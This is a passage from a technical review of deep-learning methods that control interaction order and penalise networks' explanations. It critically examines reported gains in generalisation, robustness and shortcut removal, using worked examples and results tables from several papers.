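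This curve matches the measurements only after the researchers replace n with a smaller number, arguing that much of what a network represents is redundant. For an image of 256 patches, the unadjusted formula predicts that the middle orders are more than 10^30 times weaker than the lowest, so the theory predicts a dip but not its depth. A dip may also be weak evidence about learning, because averaging over many contexts shrinks any effect whose sign varies between them, even in a network with random weights.

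### Why the two kinds of order do not conflict

A U-shape that lasts throughout training is consistent with the two-phase account, in which networks learn simple interactions first and complex ones later. This is because complexity in that account is the number of parts that make up an AND-OR interaction, while context order is the number of other parts visible when researchers measure a pair.

Suppose the only interaction in a network is a second-order AND effect of 3 between patches a and b. The pair scores 3 at every context order, because the other patches make no difference. If the effect also requires patch c, the pair scores 3 when c is visible and 0 when c is masked, so its average score rises steadily with context order.

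OR interactions produce the opposite slope. If any one of several patches is enough to raise the output, a and b can substitute for each other only while the other patches are masked, so their joint effect is strongest in small contexts and fades as more of the image becomes visible. A network that contains both kinds of interaction can have a U-shaped curve, and the curve can keep roughly the same shape while the patterns that produce it change.

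A large number of combinations also has opposite effects on the two measures. The two-phase studies add up strengths, so the middle orders, which have the most combinations, are the strongest in an untrained network. Context order averages over sets instead, so having many sets makes the middle orders weaker.

### Training a network to favour an order

To control context order during training, the researchers compare the network's output on two masked versions of an image. A random set S₁ contains a fraction r₁ of the patches, and a larger set S₂, which includes S₁, contains a fraction r₂. The output difference is

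Δu(r₁,r₂) = average of [v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) v(S₁)]

If every patch contributed separately, and the fully masked image gave an output of zero, doubling the number of visible patches would double the average output and Δu would be zero. Any other value of Δu would come from interactions between patches. The weight that Δu gives to each context order rises up to about r₁n, then falls to zero near r₂n, so Δu includes some interactions below the intended range.

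An encouraging loss, L⁺, treats Δu as the network's output and trains it to identify the correct class from that alone. A suppressing loss, L⁻, does the reverse. It trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when Δu is the only evidence. The experiments on images compared normal training with three kinds of modified network:

- low-order networks, trained with L⁻(0.7, 1.0)
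- mid-order networks, trained with L⁺(0.3, 0.7)
- high-order networks, trained with L⁻(0, 0.5)

The measured distributions changed as intended, so these losses do change the quantity they target.

The definition of Δu also shows how the suppressing losses act on AND interactions. When an image has many patches, an AND effect of size c among k of them adds about c(1 − 0.7ᵏ⁻¹) to Δu(0.7, 1.0). That is 0.3c for a pair, 0.51c for three patches and 0.83c for six. The low-order penalty therefore acts most strongly on complex patterns, which cause poor generalisation according to the group's account of overfitting, but it also affects simple pairs. It acts on complex patterns whether or not they generalise.

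With r₁ = 0, the high-order penalty trains the network to be unsure of the class when half the image is masked. This weakens both the contribution each patch makes on its own and simple interactions between patches.

### A smaller gap, a lower loss and a higher accuracy

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* reports each network's training loss and the gap between its training and test losses. For AlexNet on CIFAR10, the gap was 0.384 for the low-order network, 0.580 for the normal one and 0.761 for the high-order one. The paper measures generalisation by this gap, so it concludes that low-order networks generalise best.

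A gap can shrink because the test loss falls or because the training loss rises, and here both happened. Training loss was 0.093 for the low-order network and 0.004 for each of the other two. Adding each network's gap gives test losses of 0.477 for the low-order network, 0.584 for the normal network and 0.765 for the third. The low-order network's gap was 0.196 smaller than the normal network's, of which 0.089 came from its higher training loss and 0.107 from its lower test loss.

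The same addition works for the other image experiments. The 2025 paper does not give accuracies alongside these losses, but Deng and colleagues reported accuracies in 2021 for the same architectures, datasets and kinds of penalty. The table combines the two sets of figures, which may come from different training runs, so small differences between networks mean little.

| Network and data | Implied test loss: low / normal / high | Accuracy in 2021: low / normal / high |
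|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 0.477 / 0.584 / 0.765 | 86.97% / 88.52% / 88.68% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR10 | 0.455 / 0.509 / 0.616 | 89.99% / 90.50% / 90.84% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 1.85 / 2.78 / 2.91 | 58.68% / 56.00% / 56.12% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 1.98 / 2.99 / 3.36 | 55.60% / 56.16% / 55.36% |

The low-order networks had the lowest test loss in all four cases but the highest accuracy in only one. On CIFAR10, the high-order networks had the worst loss and the best accuracy. Deng and colleagues also trained VGG-19, another image classifier. Its low-order version was 2.48 points more accurate than the normally trained one on Tiny ImageNet and 0.87 points less accurate on CIFAR10. Overall, the low-order penalty raised accuracy in two of six comparisons with normal training and lowered it in four. The two gains were larger than any of the drops, but both came from a 50-class version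 of Tiny ImageNet with 2,500 validation images, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point.

Loss and accuracy can disagree because accuracy only counts right answers, while loss also depends on confidence. Suppose one network classifies 89 of 100 images correctly, giving the right class a probability of 0.99 on those images and 0.005 on the other 11. Its average loss is 0.59. A less confident network classifies 87 correctly, giving the right class a probability of 0.9 on those and 0.05 on the other 13. Its average loss is 0.48, although it makes two more mistakes. These invented figures are close to the results for AlexNet on CIFAR10, so a difference in confidence could account for the whole improvement in test loss.

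A simple experiment could check this by dividing a normal network's final outputs by a constant, chosen on validation data, to make it less confident without changing which class it picks. If its test loss then fell to that of the low-order network, the penalty would have improved calibration but not recognition. Better calibration would still help a doctor who acts on the probabilities, but not someone who needs only the label.

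The 2025 paper's experiments on tables of data show the same separation. When the task was to detect commercials in television broadcasts, the low-order network's training and validation curves almost overlapped. The high-order network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training data, but its validation loss rose sharply. Yet the paper describes the final test accuracies of all the networks as "surprisingly close". It explains that simple interactions limit how well a network fits the data while complex ones cause overfitting, and that the two effects roughly cancel. If so, changing the order of the interactions reduces one problem but worsens the other, and the penalty has not improved this trade-off.

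The evidence only partly supports the claim that complex interactions improve fitting. On Tiny ImageNet, the high-order networks had higher training losses than the normal ones (0.027 against 0.016 for AlexNet, and 0.011 against 0.006 for VGG-16).

### Attacks and masked images

The low-order networks have a clearer advantage against adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to cause a mistake. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* tests five- and eight-layer networks on the commercials task and on predicting income from census data. It uses a standard attack that follows the network's own gradients for 50 or 100 small steps. The table gives the networks' accuracy under attack.

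| Network | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercials, 5 layers | Commercials, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.40% | 44.65% | 29.76% | 28.86% |
| Normal | 38.22% | 39.33% | 27.01% | 25.92% |
| Mid-order | 15.93% | 18.10% | 23.70% | 22.55% |
| High-order | 7.31% | 2.02% | 22.00% | 20.58% |

The order is the same in every column, which is good evidence that the losses affect robustness. The benefit over normal training is modest, between 2.75 and 5.32 points, but the harm from favouring complex interactions is large on the census data. None of the networks is robust in absolute terms. Both tasks have two possible answers, so a program that always gave the more common one would score at least 50% under any attack.

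These low-order networks were also trained differently from the ones in the image experiments. Deng and colleagues, who published the same accuracies in 2021, rewarded context orders up to 0.5n and penalised those above 0.6n, giving each term a weight of 10. The image networks had only a penalty, with a weight of 1 or less. The results for loss and robustness therefore don't show that a single network has both advantages.

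Another experiment tested whether high-order networks rely more on an object's overall structure. It compared accuracy when random patches were masked with accuracy when only the edges were masked, leaving the centre intact. The high-order networks showed the largest difference, and both papers interpret this as richer knowledge of structure. But the high-order penalty had trained these networks to make uncertain predictions when a random half of the patches was missing, which partly explains their poor results under random masking. Their better performance with an intact centre does show that they could still use a connected region.

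### Cost and missing comparisons

Training with context order takes much less computation than training with exactly calculated AND-OR interactions, because the program can sample masked images instead of processing every possible version. Deng and colleagues report that 200 epochs of VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet took 9.25 hours normally and about 27 hours with either loss. Measuring the resulting distribution takes more work. They sampled 50 images, 200 pairs of patches per image and up to 100 contexts at each of 13 orders. Each joint effect needs four outputs, so this required up to 52 million passes through the network. Repeating the sampling changed the result by less than 10%, which supports the measurement but does not show how much accuracy would vary between training runs. The tables of accuracy and loss give one figure per network, without error bars.

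Both papers compare their modified networks with normal training and with each other, but not with equally tuned weight decay, dropout or early stopping. Early stopping is an especially relevant comparison because the normal networks had almost completely fitted their training data, and test loss may start to rise late in training. Stopping earlier might have brought much of the same reduction in test loss in less time. Ordinary training on partly masked images is another relevant comparison, since the low-order penalty also exposes the network to images with 30% of their patches missing. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from seeing incomplete images and would not need the theory of interactions. The penalty also roughly triples the training time for VGG-16, so about three normal runs could be done in the time taken by each penalised one.

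## How does a penalty on a network's explanations work?

An explanation penalty controls which parts of the input a network relies on, whereas the interaction losses control how complex the network's patterns are, whatever those patterns show. To stop a network from relying on a coloured patch beside a mole, for example, researchers need a way to measure how much it relies on the patch at every training step, and a reason to think it is wrong to do so.

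### Penalising the input gradient

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) measured dependence with the input gradient, which gives the change in the output for a slight change in each pixel or other input feature. It resembles the gradient used in training, except that the weights stay fixed.

A person supplies a mask A, in which A_nd is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to training example n and 0 otherwise. If ŷ_nk is the probability that the network gives to class k on example n, the penalty is

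R = Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)²

The total loss is the task loss plus λR plus ordinary weight decay. The task loss is the cross-entropy, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the mask is 0 everywhere, R has no effect. If it is 1 everywhere, R discourages sensitivity to every feature. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) points out that this second case is nearly the same as "double backpropagation", which Drucker and Le Cun proposed in 1992 to improve generalisation, not to control explanations.

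Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients of features that a person has marked as irrelevant. They leave the gradients of relevant features alone because nobody knows in advance how large those should be. They use a penalty instead of deleting the marked features because the person's marking may be imprecise.

The sum over classes looks odd, since the wrong classes count as much as the right one. A classifier with K classes computes a score z_k for each class and converts the scores to probabilities, and the derivative then works out as

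∂/∂x_d Σ_k log ŷ_k = Σ_k (1 − Kŷ_k) ∂z_k/∂x_d

With two classes and a single score z, this reduces to (1 − 2p) ∂z/∂x_d, where p is the probability of the positive class.

### An example with two features

For example, a logistic classifier with two features computes p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)). In the training data x₁ and x₂ always agree, but x₂ is a shortcut, so the mask marks x₂ as irrelevant. The penalty on one example is (w₂(1 − 2p))². The table shows three choices of weights for a positive training example at (1, 1), and what happens when the shortcut reverses.

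| Weights (w₁, w₂) | p at (1, 1) | Task loss | Penalty on x₂ | p when x₂ becomes −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.28 | 0.269 |
| (3, 0) | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.953 |
| (−2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.018 |

The weights (1, 2) and (3, 0) give the same prediction whenever the features agree, so their task loss is the same. The penalty is lower for the weights that still work after the shortcut reverses.

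Without the sum over classes, (1, 2) would get a penalty of only 0.008 using the squared gradient of p, or 0.009 using that of log p. Both penalties shrink towards zero as the network becomes more confident, so a confident network could rely on the shortcut with almost no penalty. The summed version approaches w₂² instead. In practice, Ross and colleagues found that log-probabilities worked better than probabilities, but that the sum was only slightly more stable than the log-probability of the predicted class.

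The weights (−2, 2) show a weakness of this form, which is that the penalty is zero at p = 0.5 however large w₂ is. The sum of log-probabilities measures how far the prediction is from total uncertainty, which is why *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls a closely related penalty "certainty sensitivity". A prediction of exactly 0.5 is totally uncertain, and slight changes in x₂ barely move it away from that point. The high task loss normally keeps a network from settling there.

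A network can therefore lower the penalty by becoming less confident as well as by ignoring x₂. At (1, 2), a small decrease in w₂ lowers the penalty by 3.93 per unit, but a small decrease in w₁, the weight on the legitimate feature, also lowers it by 0.65 per unit. With λ = 1, the penalty pushes w₁ down about 14 times as hard as the task loss pushes it up. This downward pressure disappears once w₂ is close to zero, and the task loss can then increase w₁ again.

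### The first tests

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on small networks with two hidden layers, using data with known shortcuts. In their simplest test, images of 5 × 5 pixels belonged to one class if the four corners had the same colour and the three top-middle pixels had different colours. Images in the other class met neither condition. Either rule was enough to classify every image, and networks trained in the ordinary way always learned the corner rule. Penalising the corners made the network learn the other rule instead. This required masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every minibatch included some masked images.

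The second dataset joined measurements of breast tumours to unrelated measurements of iris flowers that also predicted the label. Without the penalty, average test accuracy over 350 random splits was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the researchers removed the four flower features from the test set. With the penalty, accuracy was almost identical with and without the flowers. Here the misleading features were the same four columns in every example, so a researcher who knew about them could have deleted them instead.

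Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in a randomly chosen corner, was harder to fix by deletion. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. Without a penalty, the network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set but 55% on the test set, while the same architecture scored 96% on ordinary digits. Penalising the network for relying on the squares restored test accuracy to that level.

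These tests show that the penalty can steer a network away from a shortcut when someone knows exactly where the shortcut is. The squares never overlap the digit, so a mask on pixels separates them perfectly. But many shortcuts, such as the colour of an object, occupy the same pixels as the feature that matters, so a mask can't isolate them.

There are several ways to measure how much a network depends on a feature. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares five, including the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and the effect of deleting the feature. For a linear score, penalising any of them leads to the same solution, because the penalties differ only in scale and a different λ cancels that out. The variants that followed Ross and colleagues try to do better in nonlinear networks.

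### Penalising groups of features

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaced the input gradient with contextual decomposition, which measures the contribution of a whole group of features, including the interactions within it. The method splits the numbers entering each layer into β, the part that comes from the chosen group, and γ, which holds everything else. It carries both parts through the network, and at the end they add up to the class scores. The penalty is λ times the sum, over groups and examples, of the absolute difference between β, converted to the scale of probabilities, and a target value that the researcher supplies, usually zero.

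The main experiment used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the photographs of benign lesions had colourful patches beside the lesion, and none of those of malignant lesions did. Rieger and colleagues marked the patches with a program that divided each image into segments and picked out those whose colour was far from that of typical Caucasian skin. They then trained the last layers of a VGG-16 network whose earlier layers had already been trained on ImageNet.

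The table gives averages over three runs. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. F1 combines the share of cancers the network finds with the share of its cancer predictions that are correct.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
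| Ordinary, patch images removed | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The gain over discarding the images with patches is 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1. The input-gradient penalty's poor result is weak evidence against it, because memory limits required a small batch and a low learning rate and prevented a wider search of its settings.

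A test with coloured digits shows the benefit of explaining groups of features more clearly. Each digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were inverted in the test set, where an ordinary network scored 0.2%. Colour is visible in a single pixel but shape is not, so Rieger and colleagues used contextual decomposition to penalise the contribution of single pixels on their own. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, while the input-gradient penalty stayed at 0.2%. Guessing would score 10%, so the network had only partly switched to shape. Converting the images to greyscale would have removed the problem. On Decoy MNIST, where the misleading cue is not entangled with the digit's shape, the input-gradient penalty scored 99.0% and contextual decomposition 97.2%.

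The method also works on text. The researchers inserted one word into every positive film review and another into every negative one. A recurrent network trained on these reviews was 56.6% accurate on unaltered reviews, and the penalty raised its accuracy to 75.4%. With "he" and "she" as the giveaway words, accuracy on the sentences that contained them rose from 64.2% to 78.0%.

The penalty can also steer a feature's importance toward a value other than zero. Rieger and colleagues trained a network to predict reoffending with a penalty that encouraged reliance on race and its interactions with other features. Among people who did not reoffend, the share wrongly classed as high-risk fell from 47% to 39% for Black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants, while accuracy stayed about the same. Hiding race from the network barely changed the original rates.

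### Penalties without a target for each feature

Often nobody can say which pixels or genes should matter, but people have expectations about what a good explanation looks like. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, turned three such expectations into penalties. They call a penalty of this kind an attribution prior. With φ for a feature's attribution and φ̄ for its average size over the dataset, the three are:

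- smoothness in images: the sum of |φ_a − φ_b| over all neighbouring pixels a and b
- similarity of related genes: the sum of W_ab(φ̄_a − φ̄_b)² over all pairs of genes, where W_ab is the strength of their known biological connection
- sparsity in medical records: minus twice the Gini coefficient of the φ̄ values, which is lowest when a few features receive almost all the attribution

They also replaced the input gradient, because it can be nearly zero for a feature that strongly affects the output. In the logistic example with weights (1, 2), the gradient of p with respect to x₂ is only 0.09 at (1, 1), because p is already close to 1. Integrated gradients, an earlier method, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. With (−1, −1) as the reference input, where p is 0.047, it attributes 0.60 to x₂ and 0.30 to x₁, which together account for the full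 rise in p.

The choice of reference affects the result. With a black image as the reference, for example, black pixels can never receive any attribution. Erion and colleagues therefore averaged over references drawn from the training data, and called the result expected gradients:

φ_i(x) = average over x′ and α of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

Here f is the network's output, x′ is a random training example, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. An accurate value for one image takes 100 to 200 samples, but during training one sample per image was enough because the errors average out over many steps.

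The smoothness prior makes a network more resistant to noise but less accurate on ordinary held-out data. On CIFAR10, it more than doubled accuracy on images with heavy random noise but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty lowered clean accuracy only to 92.5% and modestly improved accuracy on noisy images. Fine-tuning a VGG-16 on ImageNet with the prior also lowered accuracy, from 70.9% to 69.9% after one epoch.

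The other two priors improved results on ordinary held-out data. The researchers combined the gene prior with a map of gene interactions to predict how leukaemia cells from 218 patients would respond to 145 drugs. The network predicted significantly better for new patients than one without the prior, whereas using a random map gave no significant improvement. For the sparsity prior, they drew 100 training patients from a health survey of 13,000 and predicted who would be alive ten years later. Over 200 repetitions, the prior gave a higher average AUC than penalties on the weights or input gradients. They tuned the sparsity prior and the standard weight penalties over the same 121 strengths, so those penalties were not at a disadvantage.

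### Hiding what the network ignores

Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera (2024), in *X-SHIELD*, removed the need for a human mask altogether. Their method divides an image into 64 squares and ranks them by the size of the input gradient. It then fills the lowest-ranked few per cent with the image's average colour, and penalises any change in the network's predictions:

R = KL(f(x′), f(x)) + KL(f(x), f(x′))

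Here x is the image, x′ is the same image with some squares hidden, and KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In the paper, λ is the percentage of squares hidden, and the penalty has a fixed weight of 1.

Sevillano and colleagues trained two sizes of image classifier on seven datasets. The best version of X-SHIELD was more accurate than ordinary training in 13 of 14 comparisons. On pictures of flowers, for instance, accuracy rose from 90.76% to 92.47% in the smaller network. Most datasets' results compare the best of several hiding percentages with a single ordinary run. On ImageNet, they tried only one percentage, 3%, and accuracy rose from 78.87% to 79.89% in one network. In the other, it rose from 75.66% to 76.09% according to one table and 75.86% according to another. Hiding random squares worked about as well as X-SHIELD.

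The method probably would not remove a shortcut. In the logistic example with weights (1, 2), x₁ has the smaller gradient, so a program that hides one of the two features would hide x₁. Setting x₁ to a neutral value of 0 lowers p from 0.953 to 0.881, so R is 0.072. The network can reduce R by making w₁ smaller, which leaves it more dependent on x₂, the shortcut.

### Differentiating through a gradient

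Penalties based on input gradients require differentiating twice, which is unusual. The penalty is a function of a gradient, and gradient descent needs the gradient of the penalty. The program first works backwards from the output to the input, recording every step, and then works backwards through that record to the weights.

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) counts the linear operations, such as matrix multiplications, needed to train a network with a penalty on its gradients. In a network of L layers, an ordinary training step needs 2L − 1 of them, and each penalised output adds 3L − 1. With one penalised output, a four-layer network therefore goes from 7 to 18, or 2.6 times as many, and this ratio hardly changes with depth. Penalising the gradients of ten classes separately would take 117 operations. Ross and colleagues avoid this by summing the log-probabilities first,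 so that only the gradient of the sum is needed. The modest ratio for a single output agrees with a general result about second derivatives, which Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues explain in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?* Multiplying a matrix of second derivatives by a vector takes about as much computation as finding a gradient, because the program never has to build the matrix.

Rieger and colleagues say that gradient-based penalties are often intractable to optimise exactly. They present contextual decomposition as an alternative that takes less computation, because it runs forwards through the network and then needs only ordinary backpropagation. In their own tests on Decoy MNIST, however, it was slower than the input-gradient penalty. An epoch took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 with the input-gradient penalty, 17.1 with contextual decomposition and 17.8 with expected gradients.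 Contextual decomposition also used the most memory.

When Erion and colleagues reran the code for the skin cancer experiment and trained all of VGG-16, expected gradients was faster than contextual decomposition and used less memory. They attribute contextual decomposition's reported speed advantage to the frozen early layers in the original experiment, which let Rieger and colleagues compute part of the decomposition once and reuse it. Contextual decomposition remains efficient for a few groups of features in a partly frozen network, but it is impractical for a smoothness prior, which needs a separate score for every pixel.

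X-SHIELD avoids the problem by treating the set of hidden squares as fixed at each step, so the program never has to differentiate through the ranking. It can do this because the set changes only in jumps.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* also shows that, in a network built from ReLU units, a penalty on the gradient of a class score cannot adjust the biases, the constants added in each layer. ReLU units pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so the network is linear within each of many regions of its input space. Within a region, the gradient depends on the connection weights but not on the biases. In the version of Ross and colleagues, the biases still affect the penalty through the predicted probabilities. Changing them can then lower the penalty by making the predictions less certain, without reducing the slope of any class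 score along the shortcut.

### Choosing λ

Researchers usually choose λ by validation accuracy, which is misleading if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. In the logistic example, (1, 2) and (3, 0) have equal validation loss, so there would be no reason to choose a λ large enough to remove the shortcut. If the shortcut is more reliable than the true feature, validation accuracy will be highest with no penalty.

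Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the penalty and the task loss are about the same size. In most of their experiments, this gave λ = 1,000. The value may be so high partly because an untrained network gives every class a similar probability, which makes their penalty small at the start. Setting λ ten times too high or too low made little difference, but when λ was much larger, the penalty outweighed the task loss and the network's predictions were no better than guesses.

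Later papers chose λ by other rules. Rieger and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 10,000 and, for the digit experiments, chose among them by validation accuracy. Erion and colleagues followed the equal-size rule for the gene prior. For images, they chose the λ that made attributions smoothest while keeping test accuracy within 10% of the baseline, which is why a loss of eight points could be acceptable. Because this rule used test accuracy, the clean test scores are not fully independent of the choice of λ.

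### Where the added information comes from

When x₁ and x₂ always agree in training, nothing in the data favours (3, 0) over (1, 2). Processing the same examples differently can't reveal which feature is the shortcut, so that information has to come from another source.

A human mask can reduce the number of training images a network needs. Ross and colleagues tested this on their 5 × 5 images. When the mask marked every pixel except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. When the mask marked the corners as irrelevant instead, accuracy was lower than without a mask until the training set was large enough, probably because the rule that doesn't use the corners is harder to learn.

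A mask covers only the shortcuts that someone has noticed. In the skin cancer data, by a rough count, 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones contained a ruler or other measure. Rieger and colleagues found that the network trained to ignore patches still used the rulers. Masks made by a program also depend on the assumptions behind its rules. If a rule looks for colours unlike Caucasian skin, it could mark darker skin as a patch, and the network would be trained to ignore that skin.

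A general prior requires no labels for individual images, but it has to suit the task. The map of gene interactions came from separate biological research and contained facts that might not have been clear from the patients' data alone. Smoothness is a much vaguer assumption, and it was partly wrong for clean photographs, since enforcing it lowered accuracy. The penalty on single pixels in the coloured digits is between a mask and a prior. It doesn't specify a region of any image, but Rieger and colleagues chose it because they knew that colour was the shortcut.

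X-SHIELD takes its mask from the network's own gradients, so it adds no information about the task, only the assumption that predictions should not depend on parts of the image that already affect them little. It can still improve performance on ordinary held-out data, as other regularisers do.

Ross and colleagues also used a network's own explanations to build the mask. They trained a network without a mask, marked the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trained another network with the resulting mask. Repeating this produced a series of networks that relied on different features. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the accuracy on ordinary digits, although some later networks relied on the grey squares again. The procedure does not identify which network in the series is right, so an expert still has to supply that information by inspecting the networks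 after training and choosing one.

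## On which tests have explanation penalties improved generalisation?

Researchers have tested explanation penalties on held-out data from the same source, on data in which they removed or reversed a shortcut planted in the training set, and on data from a naturally different source, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs. The same penalty can improve results on one of these tests and worsen them on another.

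Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and in 20% of the photographs the animal is too blurred to identify. A network that uses only the animal gets every clear photograph and half of the blurred ones right, for an accuracy of 90%. If the grass or sand in the background indicates the right animal 80% of the time, a network that uses the background for the blurred photographs scores 96%. In a new country where the background indicates the right animal only 20% of the time, that network falls to 84%, while the other stays at 90%. In this invented case, a penalty that makes the network ignore the background lowers accuracy by six points on data from the same source as the training set and raises it by six on shifted data.

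Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Attribution to Action* that, on same-source data, the best possible predictor given a whole object has an average error no higher than that of the best one given only part of it. The same argument applies to a whole image compared with the object alone. So with unlimited data and perfect training, a penalty that removes information cannot lower same-source error. In practice it can do so only because training data are limited and networks overfit to some of their input.

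### Held-out data from the same source

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared four penalties on PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two collections of everyday photographs that often contain several kinds of object. People had drawn a box around each object. The researchers took networks already trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on these photographs, and then trained them further with a penalty. One penalty was a general version of the one that Ross and colleagues introduced, which discourages attribution outside the boxes. Another, called the Energy loss, rewards the network for raising this share:

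share = positive attribution inside the boxes / all positive attribution

The Energy loss gave the best balance between classification performance and the share of attribution inside the boxes. But in most cases, classification got worse as attribution became more concentrated on the objects. The largest improvement in classification that Rao and colleagues cite is 1.4 points of F1, in a variant of ResNet-50 designed for computing integrated gradients quickly. In one such network, the share of attribution inside the boxes also rose by 7.2 points.

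The 1.4 points are the best of many results. For each combination of network, layer and penalty, the researchers tried three values of λ and considered the network at every epoch. They used validation data to discard any network that another one beat on both classification and localisation, then tested the rest. The penalised networks also trained for up to 50 epochs longer than the ordinary ones, but this is unlikely to account for much, because the ordinary networks had already trained for up to 300 epochs on VOC and the researchers kept the best epoch.

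Results on text are similar for one task and less clear for another. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained BigBird-Base, a language model that can read long texts, to classify short film reviews as positive or negative. People had marked the words that justified each label, and the penalty pushed the model's attributions towards those words. The researchers tried 18 versions of the penalty, combining three ways of computing attributions with six ways of measuring their mismatch with the marked words. The model was 94.2% accurate without a penalty, and between 93.8% and 94.9% with one.

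The second task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Five of the six versions that multiplied the gradient by the input raised F1 from 76.2% to about 79%. Joshi and colleagues report that no penalty significantly improved same-source performance. However, applying their stated test, a one-sided comparison of three runs with three, to the published averages and spreads gives p-values of 0.02 to 0.03 for these five versions, so the gain may be real. The five results are not independent evidence, though, because they share the same three baseline runs. If those runs scored low by chance, all five versions would look better than they are.

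Some of the penalties described earlier, such as Erion and colleagues' gene prior and X-SHIELD, also improved same-source results.

### Gains from a larger network

The most consistent recent gains on same-source data come from a method that changes the network itself. *IMPACTX* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2025) first trains an ordinary image classifier and explains its decisions with SHAP, an attribution method that estimates each image part's contribution by hiding many different combinations of parts. It then adds a second branch, nearly a full copy of the classifier, and trains it to predict the SHAP explanations. A new final classifier receives the features from both branches.

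The method raised accuracy in all nine combinations of three networks and three datasets, by an average of 2.2 points. The smallest gain was 0.24 points, for a network that was already 98.76% accurate on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The largest was 4.72 points, for MobileNet on the same data.

These results do not show that explanations produced the gain. The second branch also learns from the classification loss, so the final classifier can use features from two trained networks, which often improves accuracy even without explanations. Keeping the second branch but setting the weight of the explanation loss to zero would test for this, but the smallest weight that Apicella and colleagues tried was 0.2. They reported one accuracy per network, with no repeated runs, and did not test on shifted data. Explaining the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images also takes a lot of computation,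 about 100 million passes through the network at 2,000 evaluations per image.

According to Apicella and colleagues, the survey *Beyond Explaining* (Weber et al., 2022) sorts methods of this kind by whether the explanation changes the data, the internal features, the loss or the gradient. IMPACTX changes both the features and the loss. An explanation penalty, as the term is used here, changes only the loss, so the gains from IMPACTX are not evidence for such penalties.

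### Removing a planted shortcut

For a test with a known shortcut, Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, an artificial dataset in which every landbird in the training set appears on land and every waterbird on water. In the test set, half of each appear on the other background. The researchers used boxes for a random 1% of the training images. They also gave the validation set the same misleading pattern as the training set, so they could not use it to tell which networks would do well on the test.

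The table shows accuracy for two networks trained with the Energy loss. A B-cos network is designed so that its attributions exactly reflect each pixel's contribution to the output.

| Network and penalty | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, none | 99.4% | 96.5% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| B-cos, at the input | 99.2% | 96.6% | 40.4% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
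| ResNet-50, none | 99.4% | 97.7% | 39.6% | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50, at the input | 99.4% | 97.1% | 42.4% | 47.9% | 71.2% |
| ResNet-50, at the last layer | 99.5% | 97.0% | 56.1% | 60.7% | 78.1% |

Accuracy hardly changed on the two combinations seen in training, but most results on the new combinations improved. Overall accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 settings of network, layer and penalty.

Rao and colleagues highlight the B-cos network's 12.7-point gain on waterbirds on land, which they call the worst group. But that network was even less accurate on landbirds on water, where it gained only 3.2 points. ResNet-50 with a penalty at the last layer gained 16.5 points on landbirds on water. Applying the penalty at the input instead lowered its accuracy on waterbirds on land by 5.8 points. The results with a penalty average four runs and those without a penalty only two, and some accuracies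 varied by seven points or more between runs.

Even the best network in the table still relied heavily on the background. It classified 99.5% of landbirds correctly on land backgrounds but 56.1% on water. The penalty of Ross and colleagues worked better on digits with grey squares, where the masks covered the shortcut exactly.

The researchers also trained networks to identify the background instead of the bird. The two tasks have identical labels in the training data, so only the boxes indicate which task the network should learn, and the same ordinary networks can serve as the baseline for both. The B-cos network's accuracy on birds rose from 68.7% to 71.2% when the penalty favoured the area inside the boxes, and its accuracy on backgrounds rose from 80.1% to 83.6% when the penalty favoured the area outside.

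### Natural shifts in images

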